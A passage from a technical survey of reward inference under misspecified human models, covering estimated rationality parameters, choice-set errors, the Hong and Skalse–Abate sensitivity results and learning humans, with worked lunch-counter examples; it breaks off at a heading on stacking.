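Most systems fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues treat it as a second unknown and update a joint belief $b(\theta,\beta)$ after each demonstration:

$$b'(\theta,\beta)=\frac{P(x\mid\theta,\beta)\,b(\theta,\beta)}{\sum_{\bar\theta,\bar\beta}P(x\mid\bar\theta,\bar\beta)\,b(\bar\theta,\bar\beta)}$$

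They use 19 sets of weights, all scaled to length one so that values of $\beta$ are comparable. They pair each set with nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100, and all 171 pairs start equally likely. The sum over possible paths is too large to calculate, so they approximate it with 1,500 paths, each optimised for a random set of weights.

Suppose the person wants the cup close to the table. After a perfect demonstration, the robot's belief peaks at the right weights and the highest $\beta$. After a real person's slightly clumsy demonstration, it still peaks at the right weights, but less sharply and at a lower $\beta$.

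Now suppose the person wants the cup kept away from their body, but the robot has no feature for that distance. The demonstrated path looks like a poor choice under every set of weights, and only a lower $\beta$ makes it more probable. As $\beta$ approaches zero, every path becomes equally likely whatever the weights, so the demonstration provides almost no evidence about the reward. The robot's belief is then spread over all 19 sets of weights at the lowest values of $\beta$. A robot can then ask for clarification, or ignore the demonstration and keep its earlier belief.

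Posterior weights alone do not reveal when every candidate is wrong. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) found this in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, using a simulated arm that helps its user reach a goal. The arm had two known goals, and the test path headed straight for a third. The path was unlikely under both known goals, but slightly less so under one, and that goal's posterior probability quickly rose to 1. The estimated $\beta$ stayed low for both.

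Zurek and colleagues therefore use $\beta$ to set how much the arm helps. The user's input makes up a share $\min(1, 1/\beta)$ of the movement, so the user has full control when $\beta$ is 1 or less and a quarter of the control when $\beta$ is 4. In a test with 11 people, when the intended task was missing from the arm's list, users made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with a standard method that steered towards the most likely known goal. The two methods did about equally well when the task was on the list. After five demonstrations of a missing task, the arm could add it to the list and help with it.

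### Demonstrations and corrections on a real arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a real arm from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, past a laptop, while it held a cup of coffee. They compared four situations:

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Belief after single demonstrations | Belief after all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Right reward at high $\beta$ for 10 of 12 people | Right reward at moderate $\beta$ |
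| Avoid their own body | No | Spread over all rewards at low $\beta$ | The same, with $\beta$ lower still |
| Avoid their own body, from another starting point | No | For some paths, the laptop reward at high $\beta$ | Low $\beta$, with the laptop reward slightly ahead |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | No clear peak in the example shown | Right reward at fairly high $\beta$ |

The method worked as intended in the first two situations. In the third, some paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. After one of these paths, the robot was confident that the person cared about the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because other people took a short route that ignored the laptop. If everyone had happened to avoid the laptop, the demonstrations would have contained no evidence against the wrong reward.

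The fourth situation shows the opposite error. By the robot's measure, the best path drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Their behaviour therefore looked noisy, even though the robot could fully represent what they wanted. Zurek and colleagues similarly warn that a very clumsy user pursuing a known goal could look like someone attempting a new task.

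People can also correct a robot by pushing it as it moves. Updating the full joint belief is too slow for this, so Bobu and colleagues estimate $\beta$ from how efficient the push is. If $u$ is the push and $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, then

$$\hat\beta=\frac{m}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the cost of effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes straight down, and $\hat\beta$ is high. Someone who twists the arm to keep the cup upright may also lower it a little, but very inefficiently, so $\hat\beta$ is low. The robot then changes its weights only in so far as the push seems to be about a feature it has.

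In a user study, 12 people corrected the robot arm in four tasks, two of which concerned a feature the robot lacked. In those two, the robot ended up closer to the desired behaviour when it estimated $\beta$ than when $\beta$ was fixed. It still did not learn what people wanted, but it avoided learning something false. In the other two tasks, estimating $\beta$ made no detectable difference. People also reported less unintended learning with the estimated $\beta$, though they did not feel that the robot understood them significantly better.

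### Predicting where people will walk

The same idea helps robots keep out of people's way. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treat $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in its model, regardless of how rational the person is. When someone walks straight towards a known goal, $\beta$ rises and the predicted positions stay close to the direct route. When the person swerves for no reason the robot can identify, $\beta$ falls, the predictions spread out, and the robot leaves more room. The robot's belief about $\beta$ also drifts back towards uniform between observations, so older steps count for less.

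Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the inferred $\beta$ with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When the drone's model was complete, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill missing from the drone's map, the drone with the inferred $\beta$ kept a greater distance and arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal unknown to the drone, it kept a similar distance to the other versions but arrived several seconds sooner. Because the walks were recorded, the people could not react to the drone.

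More recent robots do this among people in real time. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, update a joint belief over each person's goal and $\beta$, and can predict one person's movements about 125 times a second. Their robot drove around a room with up to five people and had some near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people. With several people present, the predictions at first covered most of the free floor and made the robot too cautious, so Lu and colleagues ruled out predictions of fast movement for anyone standing still.

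A robot also needs time to notice that its model has failed. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated the shortest possible time for a simulated bookshop. The robot assumes a person is heading for the door and considers two values of $\beta$, 1 if that model explains the person's steps and 0 if it does not. It observes the person every 0.45 seconds. Starting from even odds, it needs between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds to become 90 percent sure the model has failed, depending on where the person starts. Someone walking at the assumed speed of 0.6 metres a second covers between 0.5 and 1.6 metres in that time.

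These are best cases, in which the person makes the most revealing moves. Near the door, a person can reveal a different aim by walking directly away from it. In a cramped corner, the few available moves fit both explanations, so detection takes longest.

An optimistic prior slows detection further. A robot that starts at even odds needs observations that favour failure by a factor of 9 to become 90 percent sure of failure. If it starts out 90 percent sure that its model works, it needs a factor of 81, and if it starts out 99 percent sure, a factor of 891. On a logarithmic scale, that is about two and three times as much evidence. Fixing $\beta$ at a high value is the extreme case, since no behaviour can then lower the robot's confidence.

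A robot that only has to avoid collisions can sensibly respond to almost any failure of its model by predicting a wider range of movements, whatever made the person swerve. A system that has to learn what the person wants needs to know why they swerved, and $\beta$ is much less useful for that.

### Errors that look like noise and errors that look like a preference

Suppose a system infers whether someone prefers healthy or tempting lunches by modelling their choices as noisily rational, with an adjustable $\beta$ and a reward gap of 1 between the meals. The person always takes the meal with the shorter queue, which the model doesn't account for. If the healthy meal has the shorter queue on half the days, both candidate rewards fit best with $\beta$ near zero and the system remains uncertain about what the person prefers, which is how the safeguard should work. But if the healthy meal has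 the shorter queue on only 38 percent of days, the system infers that the person prefers tempting food.

The woman who prefers healthy food but often gives in to temptation produces the same record. As before, noisy rationality with a preference for tempting food fits it exactly at a $\beta$ of about 0.49 and leaves no behaviour unexplained. After 300 choices, 114 of them healthy, the estimate of $\beta$ is 0.49 with a standard error of about 0.12, and more lunches would only make it more precise.

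A stricter alarm would not help. Someone who mildly prefers tempting food and really is a little noisy would also pick the healthy meal 38 percent of the time, so the system would hold the same joint belief about both people. Any threshold for $\beta$ that triggered the alarm for the woman would also trigger it for this other person, whose reward the system had inferred correctly.

An adjustable noise level can even make the answer worse. In the original two-model library, where noise was fixed, the right reward had a probability of 0.6 percent after these 300 choices. An adjustable version of noisy rationality can match any rate of healthy picks from 0 to 50 percent if she prefers tempting food and from 50 to 100 percent if she prefers healthy food, with all rates in each range equally likely. Using this version and leaving the mild-temptation model unchanged lowers the right reward's probability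 to below 1 in 50,000, because the wrong reward can now fit her rate of healthy picks exactly.

A stronger bias makes the system even more confident. If temptation reduced the woman's healthy picks to 20 percent, the best-fitting $\beta$ would be 1.39, and at 5 percent it would be 2.94. When errors fit one of the candidate rewards, the system treats them as evidence for that reward, and the more consistent they are, the more rational the person appears. The system's confidence falls when the errors fit none of the candidates, because it then needs a low $\beta$ to account for them.

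Habits can also mislead a robot that treats unexplained behaviour as noise. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. A system that assumes noisy rationality and knows the commuter wants the shortest route still predicts that route on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent. If the system has to infer the reward, the four identical choices look like a strong preference for the longer route.

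Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative to noisy rationality applies the noise to whole policies. Under this model, a person is more likely to have a policy that earns more reward, but keeps to whichever policy they have, so past errors help to predict future ones. Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which the reward was known. Noisy rationality predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The alternative predicted them nearly as well as a model trained on other people's games.

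They argue that if noisy rationality cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from behaviour. This claim is slightly too strong, since a wrong human model sometimes leads to the right reward by luck. They also left reward inference with their own model to future work. But the result shows that much of the behaviour treated as noise under noisy rationality can be regular and predictable.

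Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially when the set of possible rewards is large enough that one of them usually fits. They also acknowledge that when $\beta$ does fall, they cannot tell whether the robot lacks a feature or has the wrong human model. They recommend more varied data, because a wrong reward is less likely to fit many different situations.

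The meal example partly supports this advice. Suppose the system also records 100 meals that the woman orders a day ahead, 75 of them healthy, and assumes the same reward and $\beta$ for both kinds of choice. She has now picked the healthy meal 189 times out of 400. The best-fitting $\beta$ falls from 0.49 to 0.11, and the probability of the wrong reward falls to about 86 percent. With 300 advance orders, 225 of them healthy, the probability of the right reward is more than 99 percent. But the conclusion depends on how many of each kind of choice the system happened to record.

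### Changing the assumed rationality from response to response

One value of $\beta$ for all of a person's choices cannot separate the biased ones from the rest. In May 2026, Horter and colleagues tried setting it separately for each judgement used to train a language model. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $d$ that a person's preference for one answer over another reflects a cognitive bias. For the larger of their two data sets, $\beta$ was then

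$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-30\,(0.4-d))}$$

A preference with $d=0.3$ gets a $\beta$ of about 0.95, and one with $d=0.5$ gets about 0.05. Suspect preferences therefore have much less influence on the reward. This is somewhat like tempering, which reduces the influence of all the data. The method is more a rule for weighting evidence than a model of the human, because $\beta$ depends on which answer the person chose, so the probabilities of the two possible answers need not add up to one.

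Horter and colleagues used questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. One data set had 205 questions and the other about 29,000. Each question had an unbiased answer and a biased one. They simulated the human judgements, usually with three preferences for the biased answer to every one for the unbiased answer. They then trained a reward model on these preferences, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral language model to score well on it. Before this training, the language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 percent of the time on the larger data set. Afterwards the results were:

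| Biased preferences for each unbiased one | Unbiased answers, $\beta$ fixed at 1 | Unbiased answers, $\beta$ set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased preferences to one, fixing $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did no better than fixing it at 1, and neither did choosing it at random. A simplified case with one question shows why. Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the unbiased answer minus that of the biased one, and let $\beta_u$ and $\beta_b$ be the values assigned to preferences for each. Training minimises

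$$L(\Delta)=-\ln\sigma(\beta_u\Delta)-3\ln\sigma(-\beta_b\Delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The slope at $\Delta=0$ is $(3\beta_b-\beta_u)/2$, so the learned reward favours the unbiased answer only if $\beta_u$ is more than three times $\beta_b$. A single fixed value makes the two equal, and the majority wins however small that value is.

For the same reason, identifying questions that tend to provoke bias isn't enough. When Horter and colleagues based $\beta$ only on the question, accuracy on the smaller data set was 9.4 percent, about the same as with a fixed $\beta$. When they based $\beta$ on the chosen answer, accuracy was 54.6 percent.

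The gain depended largely on how well the judge recognised a bias. On the larger data set, the judge was more than 85 percent accurate for 21 types of bias, and the improvement over a fixed $\beta$ was more than 80 percentage points for each of them. For the four types on which it was less than 55 percent accurate, the improvement was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge, reversing its scores where it consistently picked the wrong answer as the biased one.

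No real people supplied the preferences, and every question had a known unbiased answer, whereas a person's true reward is not known in advance. For the woman at the lunch counter, the same calculation would favour healthy food if her healthy picks had a $\beta$ more than about 1.6 times that of her tempting ones. But a judge that marked down every tempting pick would reach the same conclusion about someone who really prefers tempting food. Horter and colleagues recognise this risk of paternalism and defend reinterpreting people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have established a bias.

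## How far a slightly wrong human model can move the inferred reward

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives an example of a robot that is wrong about the options a person considered. A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging, without noticing a plainer, cheaper packet with more peanuts that they would have preferred. If the robot assumes that the shopper compared both packets, it concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

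One mistake about the shopper has led the robot to infer a reward that is backwards. The designers of a bias library might hope to avoid such results by adding human models until one comes close to the real person. Whether this works depends on how far a small error in a human model can move the inferred reward, and researchers disagree about that.

Adding the right model does help with the shopper. Suppose the robot uses noisy rationality and expects people to buy the packet they prefer 75 percent of the time. Each flashy purchase triples the odds that the shopper prefers flashy packets, so after five the robot is 99.6 percent sure. Now suppose the robot also considers a second human model, equally likely at the start, in which the shopper notices only the flashy packet. This model predicts five flashy purchases with certainty whatever the shopper prefers, while noisy rationality gives them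 a probability of about 12 percent. The robot's confidence in the wrong reward falls to about 55 percent, and further flashy purchases bring it closer to 50.

### Errors about what the person could have chosen

The formula for noisy rationality divides by a sum over all the actions available to the person, so the robot needs a list of those actions, called the choice set. If the person does something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can tell that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied errors that the robot can't detect this way. They sorted these errors by whether the robot's list left out available actions, included unavailable ones, or did both, and by whether the person could choose the best option from the robot's list and the true list combined.

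They tested each kind of error in four gridworlds, which are simulated grids of squares, here with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from their own list. The robot then inferred how much the person minded lava and delay, once with the person's real list and once with a wrong one. If the wrong list produced a narrower belief than the real one, it had made the robot overconfident. Regret was the true reward that the robot lost by using the wrong list, so it was negative when the error happened to help. Each row of the table covers 24 randomly generated cases:

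| Robot's list | Could the person choose the best option? | Usual effect on the robot's belief | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| Some options missing, others added | Yes | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | Underconfident | 0.23 |
| Some options missing, others added | No | No clear tendency | 2.06 |

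The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two lists turns one kind of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from either list and each swap is equally likely.

The last row includes a case with a regret of 24.7, while the largest regret in the two rows above it is 1.6. Regret this high occurs when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, the person can choose between two long paths through a lot of lava, and takes the one with slightly less. That path is on the robot's list, but every other path on the list is shorter and touches less lava, so the robot infers that the person wants a path that is as long and touches as much lava as possible.

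This complete reversal cannot happen if the person considered at least two options of different value and the robot's list includes everything the person considered, because the list then contains something worse than the person's choice. The shopper considered only one packet, so the robot could get the reward backwards even though its list left nothing out.

In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person had a more realistic bias. They considered only paths that ended at the goal, because many people take "goal" to mean the place where a task ends. The best path avoided the lava but did not end at the goal, so the person demonstrated a long path through lava instead. The robot assumed that they had considered and rejected the best path, and it formed a very inaccurate belief about the reward. The regret was 0.666, and the entropy change was −0.614, so the robot was less certain than it would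 have been if it had known which paths the person had considered.

Misspecification therefore does not always cause overconfidence. But the robot had seen only one demonstration, and if the person kept giving similar ones, the posterior would still collapse onto the least-wrong reward.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot's list of options the person might have considered should be too long rather than too short, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. Their two realistic examples weaken this advice, because in both, problems arose when the person (the shopper in one, the person heading for the goal in the other) considered fewer options than the robot assumed.

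### A bound on the error in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked the question more generally in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe a reward by one or more numbers, written $\theta$, and measure error as the squared distance between the inferred and true $\theta$. Their observer picks the single reward that makes the data most probable. With enough data, the posterior under one human model usually concentrates on that same reward, so their results also apply to each human model in a bias library.

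The first theorem gives a discouraging result for actions that vary continuously. For any human model, any recorded data and any limit on the model's KL divergence, however small, there is a possible person within that limit whose reward the observer infers badly. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two rewards.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A person with $\theta$ near 0 likes low numbers, and one with $\theta$ near 1 likes high ones. The observer assumes noisy rationality, and the real person follows that model with one exception. If their $\theta$ is below 0.001, they are about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval next to 1. If such a person's only recorded choice is 1, the observer infers that $\theta$ is near 1, when it is really near 0. Yet if the interval covers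 a trillionth of the range, such a person picks a number in it only about once in 1,700 choices, and the KL divergence between the real and assumed choice distributions is about 0.01 nats.

Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to affect exactly the recorded actions. It also requires infinitely many possible actions. With only two meals to choose from, a small KL divergence means the predicted frequencies are close to the real ones.

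Their second theorem is more encouraging. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward as the reward changes, with a curvature of at least some positive number $c$. They call this strong log-concavity. Write $p$ for the person's real behaviour, $q_\theta$ for the model's prediction with reward $\theta$, $\theta^*$ for the true reward and $\hat\theta$ for the inferred one. Then, averaged over data sets and over the situations the person meets,

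$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{\theta^*})$$

With unlimited data, the reason is simple. The inferred reward minimises the KL divergence, which under the assumption is shaped like a bowl with a curvature of at least $c$. Moving a distance $x$ from the bottom of such a bowl raises the divergence by at least $cx^2/2$, so

$$\frac{c}{2}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{\theta^*})-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{\hat\theta})$$

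Dropping the last term, which cannot make the right side larger, gives the bound.

For the woman at the lunch counter, the bound holds but is too loose to prevent the observer from inferring the opposite of her true preference. Let $\theta$ be the reward of the healthy meal minus that of the tempting one, somewhere between −1.10 and 1.10, and suppose the observer assumes noisy rationality with $\beta=1$. The curvature is then at least 0.1875. Her true $\theta$ is 1.10, which would lead her to pick the healthy meal 75 percent of the time without temptation. She actually picks it 38 percent of the time, so the KL divergence at the true reward is 0.305. The bound therefore allows an error of at most 1.80 in the inferred $\theta$. The observer infers −0.49, an error of 1.59.

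The bound becomes useful when temptation is weaker. If she picked the healthy meal at least 53 percent of the time, the bound would guarantee that the inferred preference had the right direction. The true threshold is 50 percent, so the bound is only slightly stricter than necessary here.

### Where the assumption fails, and what the experiments found

Strong log-concavity rules out cases where raising a reward makes an action less attractive and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues suggest that people rarely behave this way. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

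But they also give a simple counterexample. From the centre of a three-by-three grid, going up is worth either $\theta$ or $10-\theta$, whichever is larger. It is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If an observer often sees the person go up, a low $\theta$ and a high $\theta$ both explain it well, so a slight error in the human model could move the inferred reward from one to the other.

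Hong and colleagues then tested whether more natural biases cause such jumps. In three gridworlds, an observer inferred the value of reaching a goal that was a long, risky walk away, while a nearer stopping place offered a smaller reward. The simulated people either underestimated their chance of slipping or were short-sighted. In the computer game Lunar Lander, the observer inferred where a player was trying to land. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines responded or had not finished learning the game. In all these tests, small errors in the human model went with small errors in the inferred reward.

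Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 real people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the observer a series of human models that mixed this program with a near-perfect player. As the imitation program's share of the mix increased, the error in the inferred landing place fell.

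This evidence is encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. Each mixture moved the human model directly towards the players' real behaviour, whereas a researcher who adds a plausible bias may correct one error and introduce another. The reward also had only one unknown number in every experiment, so a wrong human model had few ways to distort it.

Hong and colleagues also bounded the KL divergence itself for particular biases. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. If the observer assumes $\tilde\gamma$ and the person's factor is $\gamma^*$, the divergence is at most

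$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. The bound shrinks in proportion to the error, but it starts very high. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows 500 nats. An observer who simply guessed that all five actions were equally likely could never have a divergence above 1.6.

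### Why even a tiny error can be too much

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They measure the distance between two rewards by comparing how the rewards rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are reversed, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that someone who pursues one reward loses little of the other.

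They then ask when an observer who knows a person's whole policy is sure to infer a reward within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true one. If the observer assumes noisy rationality, the necessary and sufficient condition is that, whatever reward the person has, they behave exactly as a noisily rational person would with some reward within $\epsilon$ of it.

Noisy rationality can pass or fail this test at the lunch counter, depending on the strength of the temptation and of people's preferences for the healthy meal. The woman behaves like a noisily rational person whose $\theta$ is −0.49 instead of 1.10, so her inferred reward reverses the true ranking of the two meals and is at distance 1 from her true reward. A friend with the same preference but a temptation of only 0.5 behaves like someone whose $\theta$ is 0.60, so the inferred reward ranks the meals correctly and is at distance 0. But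 noisy rationality fails the test even for this weaker temptation, unless everyone who prefers the healthy meal prefers it by more than 0.5.

Skalse and Abate had already proved in 2023 that assuming noisy rationality identifies the best policies if the real person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation and never rules out any action completely. To get the whole ranking of policies right, the person must be noisily rational, though the observer may have the wrong $\beta$. The person's $\beta$ must also be the same in every situation, which excludes someone who chooses more carefully at work than at lunch. An observer who assumes perfect rationality can tolerate no misspecification.

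The 2024 paper adds that no continuous human model is robust to small errors if the reward could be anything. Suppose one person values the healthy meal at 10.01 and the tempting meal at 10, while another has the two values reversed. With $\beta=1$, the first person picks the healthy meal 50.25 percent of the time and the second 49.75 percent, so a very small error in the human model is enough for one person's reward to be inferred from the other's choices. This mistake is as large as possible by Skalse and Abate's measure, because the two people rank the meals in opposite orders, but the two rewards are nearly the same by the measure that Hong and colleagues use.

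In this example the mistake does very little harm, since neither person cares much which meal they get. Skalse and Abate agree that rewards close to zero are not a great concern by themselves. But fixing the overall size of the reward would not remove the problem, because the two rewards in the example already have the same size. The difference in reward between the meals would have to be large enough to remove it.

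More surprisingly, they show that an observer with any error in the discount factor, however small, can infer a reward at distance 0.5 or more from the true one. For example, suppose one person can go straight to a destination worth 1 to them, or go by way of a stop worth nothing. A second person has the same reward, except that they gain 180 on arriving at the stop and lose 200 on leaving it. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the later loss counts as 180 and cancels the gain. The two people behave identically, so the observer has to infer the same reward for both.

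Now suppose the observer believes the discount factor is 0.89. Then the later penalty counts as only 178, so the stop is worth 2 under the second person's reward and ranks above going straight there. Under the first person's reward it still ranks below, so the observer's single inferred reward cannot be close to both people's rewards.

A nearly correct discount factor can lead to a reward that is not nearly correct, contrary to what Skalse and Abate first expected. For this to happen in the example when the discount factor is off by 0.01, the later penalty must be more than 100 times the reward it outweighs. A smaller error requires an even larger penalty.

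Errors about the effects of actions cause the same difficulty. Suppose that on slippery ground, a person who tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives 2 for each diagonal move and −1 for the straight one. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour on slippery ground. If every step went where the person intended, the first reward would encourage going right and the second would discourage it.

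### Why the two conclusions differ

Both sets of theorems can be true because they answer different questions:

| | Bound on the average error | Analysis of the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between rewards | Difference between their numerical parameters | Difference in how they rank policies |
| What it covers | The average over data sets, for one true reward | Every reward the person might have |
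| Number of best-fitting rewards | One | Possibly many |
| Requirement for the human model | Strong log-concavity | For small errors in behaviour, only continuity |

The example of the short-sighted walkers shows that the effect of a slightly wrong human model depends heavily on which rewards the observer considers. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the observer knew the whole reward except for the value of the goal. Changing that one number could not add a large gain at one step and cancel it at the next. Skalse and Abate allow any reward, including those with enormous gains and losses that cancel, so a tiny error in the discount factor can have a large effect on the inferred reward.

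Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real problems seldom have, and leave log-concavity mostly unexamined. The first objection is more serious for a bias library, because a reward and a bias can often explain the same behaviour equally well. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and warn that anyone who relies on their bound when its assumption is false could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

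The pessimistic results are also limited, because a single pair of strange rewards is enough to make a human model fail the test, even if it works for nearly everyone. Skalse and Abate describe a way around this. The observer picks only from a set of plausible rewards that contains the person's reward with a probability of 95 percent. If the human model passes the test within that set, the inferred reward is close to the true one with a probability of at least 95 percent. Choosing the set is hard because it has to exclude the strange rewards without excluding the true one.

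### When a nearer model brings a nearer reward

For a library, the important detail in the bound is the reward at which it measures the KL divergence. Write $e_k$ for the divergence of human model $k$ from the real behaviour when paired with the true reward, and $d_k$ for its smallest divergence with any reward. If model $k$ satisfies strong log-concavity with curvature $c_k$, then with unlimited data its inferred reward $\hat\theta_k$ satisfies

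$$\lVert\hat\theta_k-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c_k}\,(e_k-d_k)$$

BMA favours the model with the smallest $d_k$, but the error in the reward depends on $e_k-d_k$, and nobody can calculate $e_k$ without already knowing what the person wants. For the woman at the lunch counter, noisy rationality with an adjustable reward gap has a $d_k$ of zero and an $e_k$ of 0.305. The model fits her behaviour as closely as any model can but infers the opposite of her actual preference.

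Adding one good model to the library is therefore not enough. Suppose a woman prefers healthy food but picks it only 38 percent of the time. With the right reward, a temptation model predicts 40 percent, an error of just 0.0008 nats per choice. If the library also contains noisy rationality with a gap of exactly 0.49, that model matches her real rate with the wrong reward. The average then slowly settles on the wrong reward. Starting from even odds, it would take about 5,500 choices, or five years at three meals a day, to give that reward 99 percent probability.

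The good model would be enough if every pair of a human model and a wrong reward fitted the behaviour worse. Skalse and Abate prove a similar condition for a single human model, which is robust to small errors only if rewards that are far apart always lead to clearly different behaviour. For a library, the condition must hold across all the models at once. Adding a model can bring the true reward's best prediction closer to the real behaviour, but it can do the same for a wrong reward.

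When rewards vary continuously, the bound can also guarantee a small error. If every model that could end up with nearly all the weight has an $e_k$ below some number $\epsilon$ and a curvature of at least $c$, the inferred reward is within $\sqrt{2\epsilon/c}$ of the true one, whichever model that is. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $c=0.1875$, the error in the woman's $\theta$ is at most 0.33, too little to reverse a preference of 1.10. But this requires every such model to be close to her when paired with her true reward, and noisy rationality doesn't meet that condition.

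Adding human models with other biases also cannot correct an error that every model shares, such as a wrong discount factor or the false assumption that the person knows exactly where each action leads.

### People who are still learning

The error in the human model can shrink as a person learns their own preferences. A viewer who is still finding out which films they like does not at first behave as noisy rationality predicts, but may come to do so. In May 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer can recover such a viewer's reward if the viewer is noisily rational about their current estimate of each film genre's reward, and if the total error of these estimates grows more slowly than the number of choices.

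The observer simply finds the reward that would make a noisily rational person choose each genre as often as the viewer has so far. If $p_t(a)$ is genre $a$'s share of the viewer's choices before choice $t$, the estimate is

$$R_t(a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln p_t(a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'}\ln p_t(a')\Big)$$

up to an added constant. Suppose a viewer with $\beta=1$ will eventually choose thrillers over comedies 80 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39, but splits their first 100 choices evenly. After 500 choices, thrillers would make up about 74 percent of the record, and the observer would infer a gap of 1.05. After 5,000 choices, the share would be 79.4 percent and the gap 1.35.

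If the total error in the viewer's own estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than that, so its average error shrinks towards zero. This guarantee also requires the observer to know $\beta$, and it is weaker when the viewer rarely picks one of the genres, because the observer then has little evidence of how much the viewer dislikes it.

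If the observer can assume only that the viewer's average shortfall from the best genre shrinks to zero, it can find the favourite genre but not the whole reward. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer that always guesses that the viewer's latest choice is the favourite has a total shortfall at most 1 greater than the viewer's. But a viewer who always picks thrillers may like only thrillers or may like every genre equally, and the observer cannot tell which, however long it watches.

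Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave two conjectures open. If they are true, an observer of a noisily rational learner could predict the learner's eventual choice probabilities with an average error that shrinks over time, both for single choices and for sequences of decisions. Their guarantees don't cover a lasting bias, such as the temptation at the lunch counter.

Long records also matter for these guarantees. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) tested shorter records in a five-by-five gridworld with 25 possible rewards, each with a prior probability of 4 percent. When the observer assumed the learner's behaviour was already settled, the true reward's probability was barely above 4 percent after 181 attempts. The learner's earliest attempts misled the observer most. Giles and Chan take this as support for letting people practise before anyone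 records them.

Modelling the person as a learner usually helped even when the details were wrong. The simulated learners had a setting between 0 and 1 that controlled how much they relied on the rewards that followed an action rather than on their own estimates. When the true setting was 0.5, the observer could assume any value from 0 to 0.8 and still give the true reward a probability of at least 20 percent.

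A learner can even reveal more than an expert. In another of their examples, a person presses one of two buttons and receives an apple or a banana at random, whichever button they press. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A learner who gets an apple and then presses the same button again gives some evidence of liking apples.

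## Stacking: weighting models by how well they predict together

Even when a bias library contains several reasonable human models, BMA can put nearly all the weight on one that implies the wrong reward. Stacking instead chooses the weights so that the mixture of models best predicts data not used to fit them. Wolpert introduced it in 1992 to combine point predictions (single best guesses). Yao and colleagues extended it to probability distributions, which suits human models because they give a probability to every action. Predictively oriented posteriors are also chosen for how well they predict, but each is a whole distribution over parameters.

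### How stacking sets the weights

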